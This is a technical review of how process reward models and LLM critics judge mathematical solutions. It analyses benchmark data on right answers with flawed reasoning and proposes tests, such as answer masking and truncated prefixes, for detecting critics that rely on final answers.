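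*Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found about as many flaws in the work of stronger solvers. Mathematics graduate students checked the reasoning in solutions to 146 competition problems, in three rounds. The solutions came from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two reasoning models trained with rewards for right answers. The final answer was right in 117 cases (80.1%), but the reasoning was sound in only 58 (39.7%), so about half of the right answers had sound reasoning. On the 31 IMO problems, the models produced 13 right answers and no sound arguments. Guo and colleagues write in their introduction that 57.7% of a sample from OpenMathReasoning, a dataset for training solvers, contains flawed reasoning. They appear to have reversed the figure, because their results give 57.7% as the share of solutions with right answers in that sample whose reasoning is *sound*.

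*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much wider gap on IneqMath, its set of 200 new Olympiad-level problems. In each problem, the solver must find either the best constant in an inequality or the relation between two expressions. A simple example would be to find the largest C such that a + b ≥ C√(ab) for all positive a and b. A solver can try a = b = 1, find that (a + b)/√(ab) is 2, see larger values at a few other points and conclude that C = 2. The answer is right, but the solver hasn't proved it.

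Sheng and colleagues built four language-model judges to find such faults. One checks for general conclusions drawn from a few cases, one for gaps in the argument, one for rounded values where the problem needs exact ones, and one for arithmetic errors. A fifth judge checks the final answer. The table gives results for some of the 29 models they tested, with a limit of 10,000 tokens per solution. The last column is the second divided by the first.

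| Solver | Right answer | Right answer and no fault found | Share of right answers with no fault found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% | 24% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% | 13% |
| o3-mini | 62.5% | 9.5% | 15% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% | 57% |
| Average of 29 models | 43.0% | 5.0% | 12% |

The most common fault was a gap in the argument, which appeared in 85.0% of a model's solutions on average. An average of 59.7% generalised from a few cases, and only 6.8% contained an arithmetic error. A higher token limit helped some models but not others. The share of solutions with a right answer and no faults rose to about 31% for o3, but stayed at 8.0% for o1 whether it had 5,000 tokens or 40,000.

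Some of this gap comes from the test itself. About half of the problems offer a choice of six options, so a solver can reach the right answer by luck. The step judges also make mistakes. The arithmetic judge agreed with human labels only 71% of the time, and the other three agreed between 91% and 96% of the time. A solution has to pass all four judges, so a false alarm from any one of them is enough to mark a sound solution as flawed.

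All these solutions date from 2025 or earlier, and the best current solvers seem to do far better. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) had models solve 382 competition problems with definite answers and write out a full justification. They counted a solution only if the answer was right and a language model, gpt-oss-120B, confirmed that each step followed from the problem, an earlier step or a standard fact. GPT-5.6 Sol passed both checks on 93.4% of the problems, so at most 6.6% of its solutions could have a right answer but an incomplete argument by that checker's standard. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 60.7%, which puts its limit at 39.3%. Testers who want many solutions with right answers and flawed steps may therefore have to use weaker solvers or harder problems.

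### How PRMs score on these solutions

In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues of Alibaba's Qwen team picked out the 521 flawed solutions with right answers in ProcessBench and measured how often PRMs found the error. Averaged over the four subsets, their own Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B found it in 58.1% of cases and their Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B in 53.9%. None of the other public PRMs reached 40%.

These averages give each subset equal weight, but the GSM8K subset has only 7 items, while the other three have 94, 161 and 259, so a few GSM8K items can shift them noticeably. The 72B model found 2 of the 7 GSM8K errors, and one more would have raised its average by 3.6 points. If each item counts equally, its rate rises to 65.6%. Skywork-PRM-7B found 4 of the 7, which lifts its average to 27.8%, but it found only 86 of all 521 errors, or 16.5%.

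A low rate may mean that a PRM accepts flawed steps because the final answer is right, or only that it misses most errors of any kind. We can tell which by comparing the share of errors it locates in right-answer and wrong-answer solutions. Zhang and colleagues do not report the wrong-answer rate, but we can calculate it from their other results. On Omni-MATH, for example, the 72B model located 64.8% of the 759 errors, or 492. Of these, 167 were in right-answer solutions, which leaves 325 in the 500 wrong-answer solutions, or 65.0%. The table uses the same calculation for seven PRMs and gives all figures as percentages of errors located.

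| PRM | MATH, right answer | MATH, wrong answer | OlympiadBench, right answer | OlympiadBench, wrong answer | Omni-MATH, right answer | Omni-MATH, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 76.6 | 73.8 | 62.7 | 69.6 | 64.5 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 68.1 | 68.0 | 48.4 | 58.0 | 56.0 | 54.8 |
| Qwen PRM trained on PRM800K | 50.0 | 47.6 | 31.7 | 37.0 | 28.2 | 30.6 |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | 27.7 | 38.0 | 18.0 | 28.2 | 20.8 | 24.2 |
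| Skywork-PRM-7B | 26.6 | 47.0 | 14.3 | 19.0 | 13.1 | 14.4 |
| Math-Shepherd | 12.8 | 19.0 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 14.7 | 14.0 |
| Qwen PRM trained on Math-Shepherd labels | 9.6 | 20.6 | 4.3 | 8.4 | 1.2 | 5.4 |

On MATH and Omni-MATH, the three PRMs at the top find errors almost as well when the final answer is right as when it is wrong. On OlympiadBench, they do five to ten points worse when the answer is right. With only 161 items, gaps of five to seven points could be chance, but the 7B model's gap of 9.6 points is less likely to be. The PRM trained on PRM800K misses most errors on the harder problems whether the final answer is right or wrong, so its weakness is mostly in finding errors generally.

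Skywork-PRM-7B shows the clearest sign of relying on the final answer. On MATH, it located 47.0% of errors when the answer was wrong and 26.6% when it was right. The Qwen PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo step labels found errors about half as often on MATH when the answer was right, and less often still on Omni-MATH. EurusPRM-Stage2's rate also fell by about ten points on MATH and OlympiadBench. Its developers derived its step scores from a model trained only on outcome labels.

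Skywork's gap nearly disappears on Omni-MATH. We'd expect this if Skywork used answer matching or reachability prediction, since both require some estimate of the right answer, which a 7B model seldom has on Olympiad problems. But Skywork finds so few errors there that the gap could hardly be large. A gap alone also doesn't prove a shortcut. Mistakes that leave the final answer correct may be harder to detect than mistakes that make it wrong, in which case a PRM that does check the steps would also show a gap.

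The rates mean little without the share of fully correct solutions that each PRM passes. EurusPRM-Stage2 located 20.8% of the errors in right-answer solutions on Omni-MATH, more than Skywork or Math-Shepherd, but it passed only 19.1% of the fully correct solutions. It flags most solutions, so some of its flags land on the right step. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B passed 78.8% of the fully correct solutions, so its flags are much stronger evidence of an error.

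### Monte Carlo, model and human labels

Zhang and colleagues also tested how the source of the step labels affects a PRM. They labelled 860,000 solutions twice, once by the Monte Carlo method and once by asking Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to judge each step. They trained a PRM on each set of labels and compared these two PRMs with others trained on PRM800K and on the public Math-Shepherd labels. In the best-of-8 test, each PRM picked one of eight solutions to every problem in seven benchmarks.

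| Source of step labels | Training solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 | Omni-MATH: errors located | Omni-MATH: correct solutions passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 | 12.1 | 54.4 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 | 22.3 | 95.4 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 | 29.8 | 86.3 |
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 | 4.0 | 95.0 |

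The PRMs in the first three rows rank in the opposite order on ProcessBench from best-of-8. The PRM trained on human labels comes last in best-of-8 but first on ProcessBench. It was trained on less than a third as much data as the other two, and only on problems from MATH. The best-of-8 order is also reversed on the 521 flawed solutions with right answers.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to best-of-8 scoring, which gives credit for right answers, the same thing Monte Carlo labels predict. A PRM that checks steps loses credit whenever it passes over a flawed solution that has the only right answer among the eight. On problems as hard as those in Omni-MATH, about half of the solutions with right answers are flawed, so such losses could be common.

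Their results on combining step scores support this explanation. A tester can rank whole solutions by the product of the step scores, the lowest score or the last score. The last score worked best for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, while the product or the lowest score worked better for the other PRMs. If a step-checking PRM scored the steps of Solution B at 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, the product would be about 0.08, but the last score would be 0.9 and would not reflect the flaw. For a PRM that predicts success, the last score is the natural choice because it is the only one based on the whole solution.

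The reversal is less certain than the explanation suggests. Monte Carlo labels beat human labels by one point in best-of-8, and nearly 70% of that gap comes from one benchmark, Minerva Math, where the scores are 41.9 and 37.1. On OlympiadBench, where right answers with flawed steps are common and human labels should lower the score most, the human-labelled PRM scored slightly higher, at 44.0 against 43.6. Math-Shepherd labels, which are also Monte Carlo labels, gave the worst best-of-8 result. All four PRMs scored below 66.2, the result of taking the most common of the eight answers.

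Best-of-8 seems to barely distinguish PRMs that differ greatly in their ability to find errors. The clearest evidence comes from Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, an outcome reward model from the same team, which gives one score to a whole solution. It reached 68.9 in best-of-8, almost the same as the 69.3 of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B. When Zhang and colleagues ran the outcome model on ProcessBench, scoring each solution one step at a time, it got 38.9, about half the PRM's 78.3.

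The first two rows of the table compare label sources on the same solutions, so that comparison is well controlled. The comparison with human labels is weaker because PRM800K contains different problems and solutions from different solvers. Human labels also didn't always lead to higher scores on ProcessBench. On GSM8K, the Monte Carlo PRM scored 74.0 and the human-labelled one 68.2. Completions are more reliable on easy problems, where the completing model usually reaches the right answer from a valid step and few right answers rest on flawed steps.

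### The most a critic can score by trusting the answer

A critic that accepts every solution with a right final answer would get its highest possible score on ProcessBench by correctly identifying the first wrong step in every other solution.

To calculate it, we first have to know that every wrong-answer solution has a labelled error. It does, because Zheng and colleagues discarded the few solutions (under 1%) that had a wrong answer but in which the annotators found no mistake. Let W be the number of wrong-answer solutions and R the number of right-answer, flawed-step solutions. The critic locates W of the W + R errors and passes every correct solution, so with a = W/(W + R) its score is

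F1 = 2a / (a + 1) = 2W / (2W + R).

On OlympiadBench, a is 500/661 and the score is 1000/1161, or 86.1. On Omni-MATH, a is 500/759 and the score is 1000/1259, or 79.4. The table compares these ceilings with two real critics' scores.

| Subset | Wrong answer (W) | Right answer, flawed step (R) | Most errors located | Ceiling on F1 | o1-mini | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 | 96.6% | 98.3 | 93.2 | 87.3 |
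| MATH | 500 | 94 | 84.2% | 91.4 | 88.9 | 80.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 75.6% | 86.1 | 87.2 | 74.3 |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 | 65.9% | 79.4 | 82.4 | 71.1 |
| Average | | | | 88.8 | 87.9 | 78.3 |

Headline scores are averages, and a critic that accepts every right answer can average at most 88.8. OpenAI's o1-mini had the best average in the first round of tests, 87.9. Because that is below 88.8, the average alone can't rule out that o1-mini accepted every right answer, but its scores on OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH do.

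A score below the ceiling doesn't show that a critic trusts the answer. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scores below it on every subset, yet found nearly two-thirds of the errors in right-answer solutions on Omni-MATH. The ceiling assumes that a critic locates every error in wrong-answer solutions. No real critic does, so the ceiling greatly understates how many errors in right-answer solutions a critic must find to reach a given score. The minimum of 68 such errors for o1-mini on Omni-MATH rests on the same assumption. If o1-mini located a more realistic 80% of the errors in wrong-answer solutions, it must have found 168 of the 259 in right-answer solutions.

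The same reasoning applies to newer critics. *OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) reports plain accuracy on ProcessBench, using a majority vote over eight answers. The answer-trusting critic would get 521 of the 3,400 solutions wrong, for an accuracy of 84.7%. gpt-oss-120B scored the same when it had to locate the error. The paper also reports a looser measure, which only requires the critic to notice that a solution contains an error. On that measure, the answer-trusting critic would still get no more than 84.7%, while gpt-oss-120B got 96.2%. If that figure weights all 3,400 solutions equally, gpt-oss-120B misjudged about 129 of them. Even if all 129 were flawed solutions with right answers, it must have rejected at least 392 of the 521, or 75%. The same bound for DeepSeek-R1-0528 is 74%.

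These bounds are strong evidence that the best open reasoning models of 2025 did not simply defer to the final answer on ProcessBench. Giving them the reference answer didn't make them defer either. With it, gpt-oss-120B's accuracy on the looser measure fell only from 96.2% to 95.7%. However, the bounds only cover whether these critics noticed an error, and don't show how often they located it correctly.

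Measuring the location rate directly would be better than bounding it, and would take no extra work. ProcessBench records whether each solution's final answer is right, so anyone who runs a critic on it can report the rate separately for flawed solutions with right answers.

### Disagreement over what counts as a flaw

All of these figures depend on what the annotators or judges count as a flawed step, and their standards differ, especially for gaps in an argument. In ProcessBench, a missing justification is an error if it affects the validity of the solution. The gap judge in IneqMath also flags vague derivations and unexplained transitions, while Wu and colleagues had their annotators tolerate minor gaps. A solution that skips routine algebra could therefore be marked flawed in IneqMath but correct by Wu and colleagues' annotators.

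Petrov and colleagues point out that the right amount of detail depends on the reader, since an expert can supply steps that a student needs to see. In one experiment, they asked models to write more concisely and checked the solutions as before. The share that passed fell by a median of 5.5 points with a mild request and 10.9 points with a strong one, and by 31.7 points for the worst-affected model. The shorter solutions skipped important steps or stated them without proof. Some of the models could presumably have supplied the missing steps, since they had done so before they were asked to be brief. In such cases the checker finds a fault in the writing, but the reasoning may have been sound.

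Whether a guess counts as a flaw is also open to dispute. Guo and colleagues classified 59.8% of the errors they found as logical fallacies and 34.1% as solutions by guessing, which includes spotting a pattern in a few cases and assuming that it continues. If a problem asks only for a number, a solver that tries some cases and openly conjectures the answer has stated nothing false. But Sheng and colleagues told their solvers to give rigorous steps, and a conjecture fails that standard. Similarly, their judge allows a solver to approximate √2 as 1.414 to build intuition, but not when the final result depends on it.

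Labelling is also harder when a reasoning model makes a mistake and later corrects it. ProcessBench's rule would put the label on the original mistake, even if the corrected argument is sound. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by first having a language model summarise each solution without the abandoned attempts, then judging only the summary.

The critic OPV checked 674,000 mathematical solutions from a public training set, all of which had passed an answer check. It judged each solution eight times, and the 53,700 solutions with at least six judgements reporting an error were flagged. Experts checked 50 of these and upheld 88% of the flags, which puts the share of flawed solutions at 7.0% or more. This figure isn't comparable with the 51.8% in Omni-MATH, because the training set has a different mix of problems, its solutions come from a stronger solver, its annotation standard is more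 lenient, and solutions with fewer than six votes against them don't count as flawed.

Summaries can also create or remove flaws. Two of the 50 checked solutions were correct, but their summaries left out part of the argument. This check would not detect cases where the summarising model repaired a bad step, because the experts looked only at solutions the critic had flagged.

A critic's score also depends on how its prompt defines a flaw. Guo and colleagues measured QwQ-32B's F1 at identifying flawed solutions. It scored 52.9 with a general instruction to verify the solution, 66.7 when they added a list of error types, such as guessing and circular reasoning, and 74.3 when it also judged each step separately. The original failures may therefore have come partly from a prompt that defined flaws more loosely. But the improvement is hard to interpret, because this F1 also rises when a critic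 just rejects more. On the 146 problems with definite answers, 88 of the solutions were flawed, so a critic that rejected every solution would score 75.

The best items for testing shortcuts are solutions like B, where the flawed step uses a rule that is false by any standard. A critic that accepts B either didn't check the cancellation or checked it badly, whereas a critic that accepts a terse solution may have checked every line and filled in the gaps itself. The 521 solutions in ProcessBench include both kinds, and Zheng and colleagues did not ask their annotators to record the type of error, so the published detection rates can't be broken down by kind.

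## Hiding the final answer and cutting the solution short

Solutions with a right answer and a flawed step are hard to collect in large numbers, and experts disagree about many of them. A tester can get similar information by editing ordinary solutions, either removing only the final answer or cutting the solution off partway. A critic that only matches answers should then do much worse, while one that checks the steps should still find any error that remains in the text.

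### How to hide an answer

Deleting the last line of a solution is rarely enough to hide the final answer. In the cosine problem from ProcessBench, the two steps before the answer of 28 contain cos(−28°) and cos 28°, so the tester has to put a placeholder in both. The faulty step still claims that cos 208° equals cos(180° − 208°), which a step checker can reject without knowing the result. An answer matcher can no longer compare the right answer, 152, with the solution's answer.

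Answers also appear in many forms. In *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to mask them. They prompted it to replace numerals and number words in any language, answers with units, decimals, fractions and ordinals, and phrases such as "the answer is 4". If the answer is that the problem can't be solved, the model masks that too. It leaves the number alone where the reasoning only restates the problem, and it keeps the sentence order and line breaks. In a stricter version, the team deleted every sentence or clause that stated the answer or clearly gave it away.

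A full mask sometimes hides the error too. In Solution C, the wrong sum 2/8 equals the final answer 1/4, so a tester who replaced every equivalent form would remove the mistake the critic is supposed to find. The tester therefore has to check each masked solution and drop any that no longer show the labelled error. Proofs and most other open-ended problems are unsuitable because they have no short answer to hide.

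The critic judges the original and the masked solution in separate sessions, so that it can't use the original's answer when judging the masked version. Both times, the tester asks it to name the first invalid step among those shown, or to say that there is none. Let a be the share of flawed solutions in which the critic names the labelled step when the answer is visible, and a′ the share when it is hidden. The loss a − a′ should be close to zero for a step checker and large for an answer matcher. The tester needs to run each version several times, because a text critic's verdict can vary on the same input.

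This comparison suits text critics and outcome reward models better than PRMs. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, describe the standard PRM design, in which the model reads the solution once from left to right and scores each step from the text up to that point. Hiding the last line therefore can't change the scores of earlier steps. Skywork-PRM-7B found errors on MATH more often when the final answer was wrong, but for errors before the last step, it can't have done so by comparing final answers. It may have compared intermediate values.

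### Controls for completion and incompleteness

A critic may finish the solution itself and then compare answers as usual. Its verdict then stays the same even though it never checked the steps. The results of Wu, Zhang and colleagues suggest that models can often recover a hidden answer. They tested solvers, not critics, on 158 short Chinese problems. Each was a familiar problem, changed slightly so that it had a different answer. The table averages the five models they tested in every condition.

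| What the solver received with the problem | Right answers |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 89.5% |
| Reasoning that contained the right answer | 77.0% |
| The same reasoning with the answer masked | 57.9% |
| The same reasoning without the sentences that gave the answer away | 46.5% |
| Nothing | 28.6% |

With masked reasoning, the models were right about twice as often as with no reasoning, so the remaining text must have helped them find the answer. Deleting whole sentences lowered accuracy by another 11 points, which suggests that using placeholders alone had left hints. The team takes the overall decline as evidence that language models rely more on answers than on reasoning. But copying a supplied answer makes sense for a solver graded on its answer, and we then learn little from its accuracy about how it reasons without help.

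To control for the critic working out the hidden answer itself, the tester can ask it in a separate session to fill in the missing answer, perhaps eight times for each solution, and then compare verdicts only on the solutions where it never recovers that answer. If the critic still locates the errors in these solutions, it probably isn't doing so by comparing final answers. Deleting more of the text leaves more solutions in this group but also removes more of what a step checker needs.

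The opposite problem is a critic that rejects a masked solution only because it is unfinished. Its verdict then changes for a reason unrelated to answer matching. The outcome reward model that Zhang and colleagues ran on ProcessBench may have had this problem, because it was built for whole solutions but had to score prefixes. It passed only 46.1% of the fully correct GSM8K solutions, while the team's 72B PRM passed 97.9%. Many of its false alarms probably came from prefixes that were sound but incomplete.

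A tester can reduce objections to the missing ending by telling the critic that the end is missing and that it should judge only the steps shown. The tester can measure the remaining objections by making the same cuts in fully correct solutions. The steps in those solutions contain no errors, so any increase in rejections must come from the cuts. Requiring the critic to give the number of the incorrect step also helps, because a complaint about the missing ending then doesn't count as finding an error.

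Placeholders may also make the text harder to follow. To measure this effect, the tester masks an equal number of values that are irrelevant to both the answer and the error. In the cosine solution, one such value is the 360° subtracted in the second step, because the previous step already gives the period of the cosine. If the critic locates a share a″ of the errors in these versions, then a″ − a′ estimates the effect of hiding the answer. Suppose a critic locates 60% of errors in the original solutions, 55% with irrelevant numbers masked and 40% with the answer masked. Of the 20 points lost, 5 come from the text being harder to follow and 15 from the missing answer.

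Hiding the final answer is more reliable than telling the critic to ignore it. In another experiment, Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave solvers the right answer but warned them that it was wrong. DeepSeek-R1 still answered 51.3% of the problems correctly, compared with 23.4% when it received no answer, so it evidently used the supplied answer despite the warning. When the answer came without a warning, only about 20% of responses openly referred to it, on average across ten models, so a critique may depend on the final answer without mentioning it.

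### Indirect evidence that critics rely on the answer

None of the four studies below hid the answers in worked solutions and compared a math critic's verdicts with and without them. Their evidence is indirect, but it shows several ways a critic could rely on the answer instead of checking the steps.

The closest evidence comes from the step scores of public PRMs. When a PRM ranks solutions by the product or minimum of their step scores, a single low score can decide which one it picks. Zhang and colleagues recorded where the lowest score fell in eight solutions to each problem. For Math-Shepherd, Skywork-PRM-7B and both versions of EurusPRM, it fell on the last step in more than 40% of solutions. In an eight-step solution, a randomly placed lowest score would fall on the last step 12.5% of the time. The last step usually states the answer, and the team concludes that these PRMs have drifted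 from judging the process towards judging the outcome. For the team's own PRMs, the lowest score fell on the last step much less often.

Monte Carlo step labels can teach a PRM to treat the last step differently. A finished solution has nothing left to complete, so the last step's label is the outcome label. Training on that step therefore rewards the PRM for recognising a right answer.

Still, a PRM can give its lowest score to the last step without comparing answers. If step 3 of 8 is wrong, a PRM that judges everything up to each step should give low scores from step 3 onwards, and small differences between those scores might put the lowest one at the end. Scores that stayed high after an early error and fell only when the answer appeared would be stronger evidence of a shortcut. The published percentages don't separate these two patterns, or even solutions with right answers from those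 with wrong ones. Anyone with the step scores could separate them, and could also check how often the PRM would pick a different solution without the last score.

Jia and colleagues found that a PRM trained only on outcome labels came to depend entirely on the complete solution. For each prefix, the PRM estimated the probability pₜ that the first t steps contained an error. Training compared the highest of these probabilities with the outcome label, which seems reasonable because one wrong step is enough to make a solution wrong. But the last prefix is the whole solution, so the PRM could fit the labels by judging that prefix alone. It soon gave meaningful estimates only for the whole solution and a trivial value for every shorter prefix, so such a critic would be useless on any solution whose last step was missing.

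An example shows why training allowed this. Suppose a three-step solution goes wrong at step 2. A PRM that notices the error at that step might return the probabilities 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, while one that judges only the complete solution might return 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. The highest value is 0.9 in both cases, so both PRMs get the same loss.

To prevent the collapse, the team replaced the maximum with a weighted average, Σ wₜpₜ, with each weight wₜ proportional to exp(pₜ/α). High probabilities get more weight, but every prefix contributes. With α = 1, the average is about 0.75 for the PRM that detects the error at step 2 and 0.52 for the other. Since the solution is wrong, the higher average gives a lower loss. The average would rise further if the PRM also flagged the correct first step, but similar first steps occur in solutions with correct answers, where flagging them increases the loss.

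In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic to predict from a solver's internal states whether its answers are right. In preliminary experiments, the critic generalised much better when given only the states at the answer tokens than when also given those from the reasoning. They suggest that the extra text distracted the critic, but give no figures for this comparison.

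This critic may still have received information about the steps, because the solver had already written its reasoning when it produced the answer, and its internal state could reflect that reasoning. The training set in the main experiments was also small, with 64 solutions to each of 224 problems, so a critic with more input may have overfitted. Still, the result suggests that a critic trained on outcome labels may gain little from examining the steps separately.

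The effect of showing or hiding a proposed answer is clearer in a study of medical images. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, asked six models questions about images from five datasets, then had each model judge its own answers, which included no worked steps to check. When the models saw the proposed answer and judged it directly, they accepted 68% to 76% of the wrong answers, depending on the dataset. When they first answered the question again without seeing the proposed answer and then compared the two, they accepted 83% to 95%. In 79.0% of the cases where the original answer was wrong, the new answer repeated the error or was compatible with it.

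This second procedure, answer matching, fails here because the models repeat their own mistakes. The team also found that every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than other models', after adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were. Lu and colleagues found a similar bias in mathematics. Testers who hide answers should therefore use solutions from models unrelated to the critic, because otherwise a critic that finishes the solution itself may reach the same wrong answer and accept it.

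Hiding the answer helped more when the models gathered evidence before seeing it. In another procedure that Jin and colleagues tested, the model described the image before it learned the proposed answer. It then accepted between 56% and 62% of wrong answers. A math tester could similarly ask the critic for a verdict on each step, then reveal the final answer and record whether the critic changes any verdicts. If it changes more verdicts after the reveal than when it is merely asked to look again, the answer influenced its verdicts.

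### Valid prefixes and prefixes that can still succeed

Cutting a solution short removes the answer and every step after the cut. The critic has to judge whether the remaining steps, called a prefix, contain an error. Jia and colleagues call a step erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what comes before. They set yₜ = 1 if any of the first t steps is erroneous. Otherwise yₜ = 0, and the prefix is correct.

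This definition implies that yₜ₊₁ ≥ yₜ. Adding a step can't remove an earlier error, so once a prefix is wrong, every longer prefix is also wrong, even if every later step is valid or the answer is right. For example, a five-step solution with its first error in step 3 has the labels 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. This labeling also removes the need to judge each step after the first error. The rule needs adjusting for solvers that withdraw a bad step and start again, and the team leaves such solutions out of its main analysis.

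Suppose the first error is at step k. The tester shows the critic the solution through step k − 1 in one session and through step k in another, and each time asks whether every step is valid. The critic should accept the shorter version and reject the longer one. In the cosine problem, the shorter version ends with cos 208° and the longer one with cos(−28°). The two versions differ by only one step, and neither includes the final answer unless the error is in the last step.

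The critic should get credit for a pair only if both verdicts are right. A critic that accepts everything is right about one prefix in every pair, so it scores 50% when verdicts are counted separately but 0% when pairs are counted. A critic that accepts each prefix at random with probability r gets both right with probability r(1 − r), which is at most 25%.

PRMs need no extra runs for this test, because the score they give each step is already a judgement of a prefix. The tester can measure how far the score falls from step k − 1 to step k. *EST-PRM* found that some PRMs are sensitive to a step's position, so their scores might fall at that point in any solution. To allow for this, the tester should subtract the average fall between the same two positions in fully correct solutions.

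A critic can also pass the test by predicting the chance that a solver will reach the correct answer from each prefix, because an error that ruins the answer lowers that chance from the first cut to the second. Unlike validity, though, that chance depends on which solver continues the prefix. The table gives an example of each combination of validity and chance of success.

| | A solver will probably reach the right answer | A solver will probably fail |
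|---|---|---|
| **Valid prefix** | Solution A after step 1 | A sound first step on a problem too hard for the solver |
| **Invalid prefix** | Solution B after step 1 | Solution C after step 2 |

Step checking and reachability prediction lead to opposite verdicts only on B and on the hard problem. The first steps of A and B make an especially good pair because both end at 1/4. A solver continuing from 1/4 is equally likely to succeed in either case, so a critic that accepts A's first step and rejects B's must have used something other than the chance of success. If it does so across many such pairs, written in the same style, it most likely examined how each solution reached the value.

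Testers can use published first-error labels for this comparison, although most were not made for it. ProcessBench includes flawed solutions with right answers. These supply invalid prefixes from which at least one solver reached the right answer. To estimate how often other solvers would succeed, a tester can have another solver complete each prefix several times, as in Monte Carlo labelling. The tester then selects prefixes with the same success rate, half of them valid and half invalid, so that predicting success gives the critic no advantage. The test measures how well the critic distinguishes the valid prefixes from the invalid ones.

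The hard problem in the table also shows a problem with training a PRM on success rates. If a solver finishes correctly from a sound step only twice in eight attempts, the step's soft Monte Carlo label is 0.25. Zhang and colleagues argue that when many correct steps have labels below 1, a PRM has more trouble telling right steps from wrong ones. In their first trial, PRMs trained on soft and hard labels both scored 40.2 on ProcessBench. After they removed solutions on which the Monte Carlo labels and a model judge disagreed, hard labels gave clearly better PRMs. They suspect that noise had hidden the difference in the first trial.

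### Removing the question or half of the steps

The same method can show which other parts of the input a critic uses. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) removed the question, the first half of the steps, the last half, or all the steps, leaving only the final answer. They also paired solutions with questions from other problems and, separately, changed the numbers in the question. They scored each solution with an outcome reward model or a PRM's score for the last step, so the study tests how critics rate solutions, not how they locate errors.

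The next table gives best-of-N results, averaged over four math benchmarks. The two Skywork PRMs chose among 16 solutions from a strong 7B math model. The two critics based on Llama chose among 8 solutions from a much weaker 1B model.

| Input to the critic | Skywork PRM, 1.5B | Skywork PRM, 7B | Llama outcome model, 8B | Llama PRM, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic, one solution | 64.4 | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
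| Full question and solution | 66.5 | 67.4 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Question removed | 66.1 | 67.2 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| First half of steps removed | 65.5 | 66.4 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Last half of steps removed | 64.6 | 65.5 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
| Question from another problem | 65.4 | 64.5 | 24.0 | 23.2 |

Two averages for the 7B Skywork PRM differ from those in the paper. The four benchmark scores average 65.5 with the last half of the solution removed, where the paper prints 64.5, and 64.5 with another problem's question, where the paper prints 64.7.

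Xu and colleagues emphasise how little the critics lost when the question was missing. The Skywork PRMs lost only 0.2 to 0.4 points, but they had gained just 2 to 3 points over a single solution. The Llama critics lost 2 to 3 points of a gain of 8 to 10. All four critics kept at least 70% of their gain, so they did rank solutions fairly well without the question.

The team concludes that reward models mainly judge whether a solution is coherent and don't really understand the problem. Part of the result has a simpler explanation. A worked solution usually repeats the problem's numbers and often its goal, so a critic can reconstruct much of the question. A step checker could also verify most of the algebra without seeing the question, and would miss only errors such as a misread condition or an answer to the wrong question.

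The results with mismatched questions are harder to reconcile with the team's view. With a question from another problem, the Llama critics did slightly worse than no critic at all. The team treats this as further evidence that the models favor consistency over understanding, but a good critic should do badly here too. It should reject every candidate, because none answers the question the critic was given, and its choice among them is then arbitrary. The drop shows that the Llama critics do use the question when they have one. The 1.5B Skywork PRM kept about half of its gain, which might mean that it ranks solutions by features unrelated to the question.

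However, that gain is too small to support much of a conclusion. With eight candidates instead of 16, the same PRM chose better solutions on MATH500 without the last half of the steps (87.0%) than with the full input (84.6%). Removing half of a solution is unlikely to help a critic, so differences of about two points may well be noise.

Removing the last half of the steps is the condition closest to hiding the answer. The Llama outcome model still kept about three-quarters of its gain, so most of its advantage doesn't depend on seeing the final answer. It could have found errors in the first half, predicted which solutions would succeed or relied on their style. The 7B Skywork PRM had a smaller gain and lost more than half of it. That fits its tendency to give the last step the lowest score, but it could also be noise.

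The team also kept the question and the final answer but removed everything between them. A critic that only matches answers would still have all it needs, so its score should hardly change. The scores of the 1.5B Skywork PRM changed more in this condition than in any other removal test, especially on MATH500 and OlympiadBench, so this PRM must do more than match answers. This doesn't show that it checks the steps, though, because a solution without any steps is unlike anything a PRM normally receives, and the unfamiliar input could itself change the scores.

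Jin and colleagues ran a similar mismatch test on images. They replaced each image with the most similar one from the same dataset and type of task. Of the answers the models had accepted with the original image, they still accepted 70.4% of the right ones and 66.4% of the wrong ones. Some right answers would also have been right for the new image, but the nearly equal rates suggest that using the image did little to help the models tell right answers from wrong ones.

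A mismatch test of math critics would be more informative if testers recorded the verdicts as well as the best-of-N choices. A critic should reject nearly every solution to a different problem, even if each step is valid algebra. The share it accepts would measure how often it ignores the question. Testers could then change one number in the question and see whether the critic names the first step that uses the old number. A critic that only detects a mismatch between question and solution would reject the solution but have no basis for naming that step.

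## Problems the critic cannot solve

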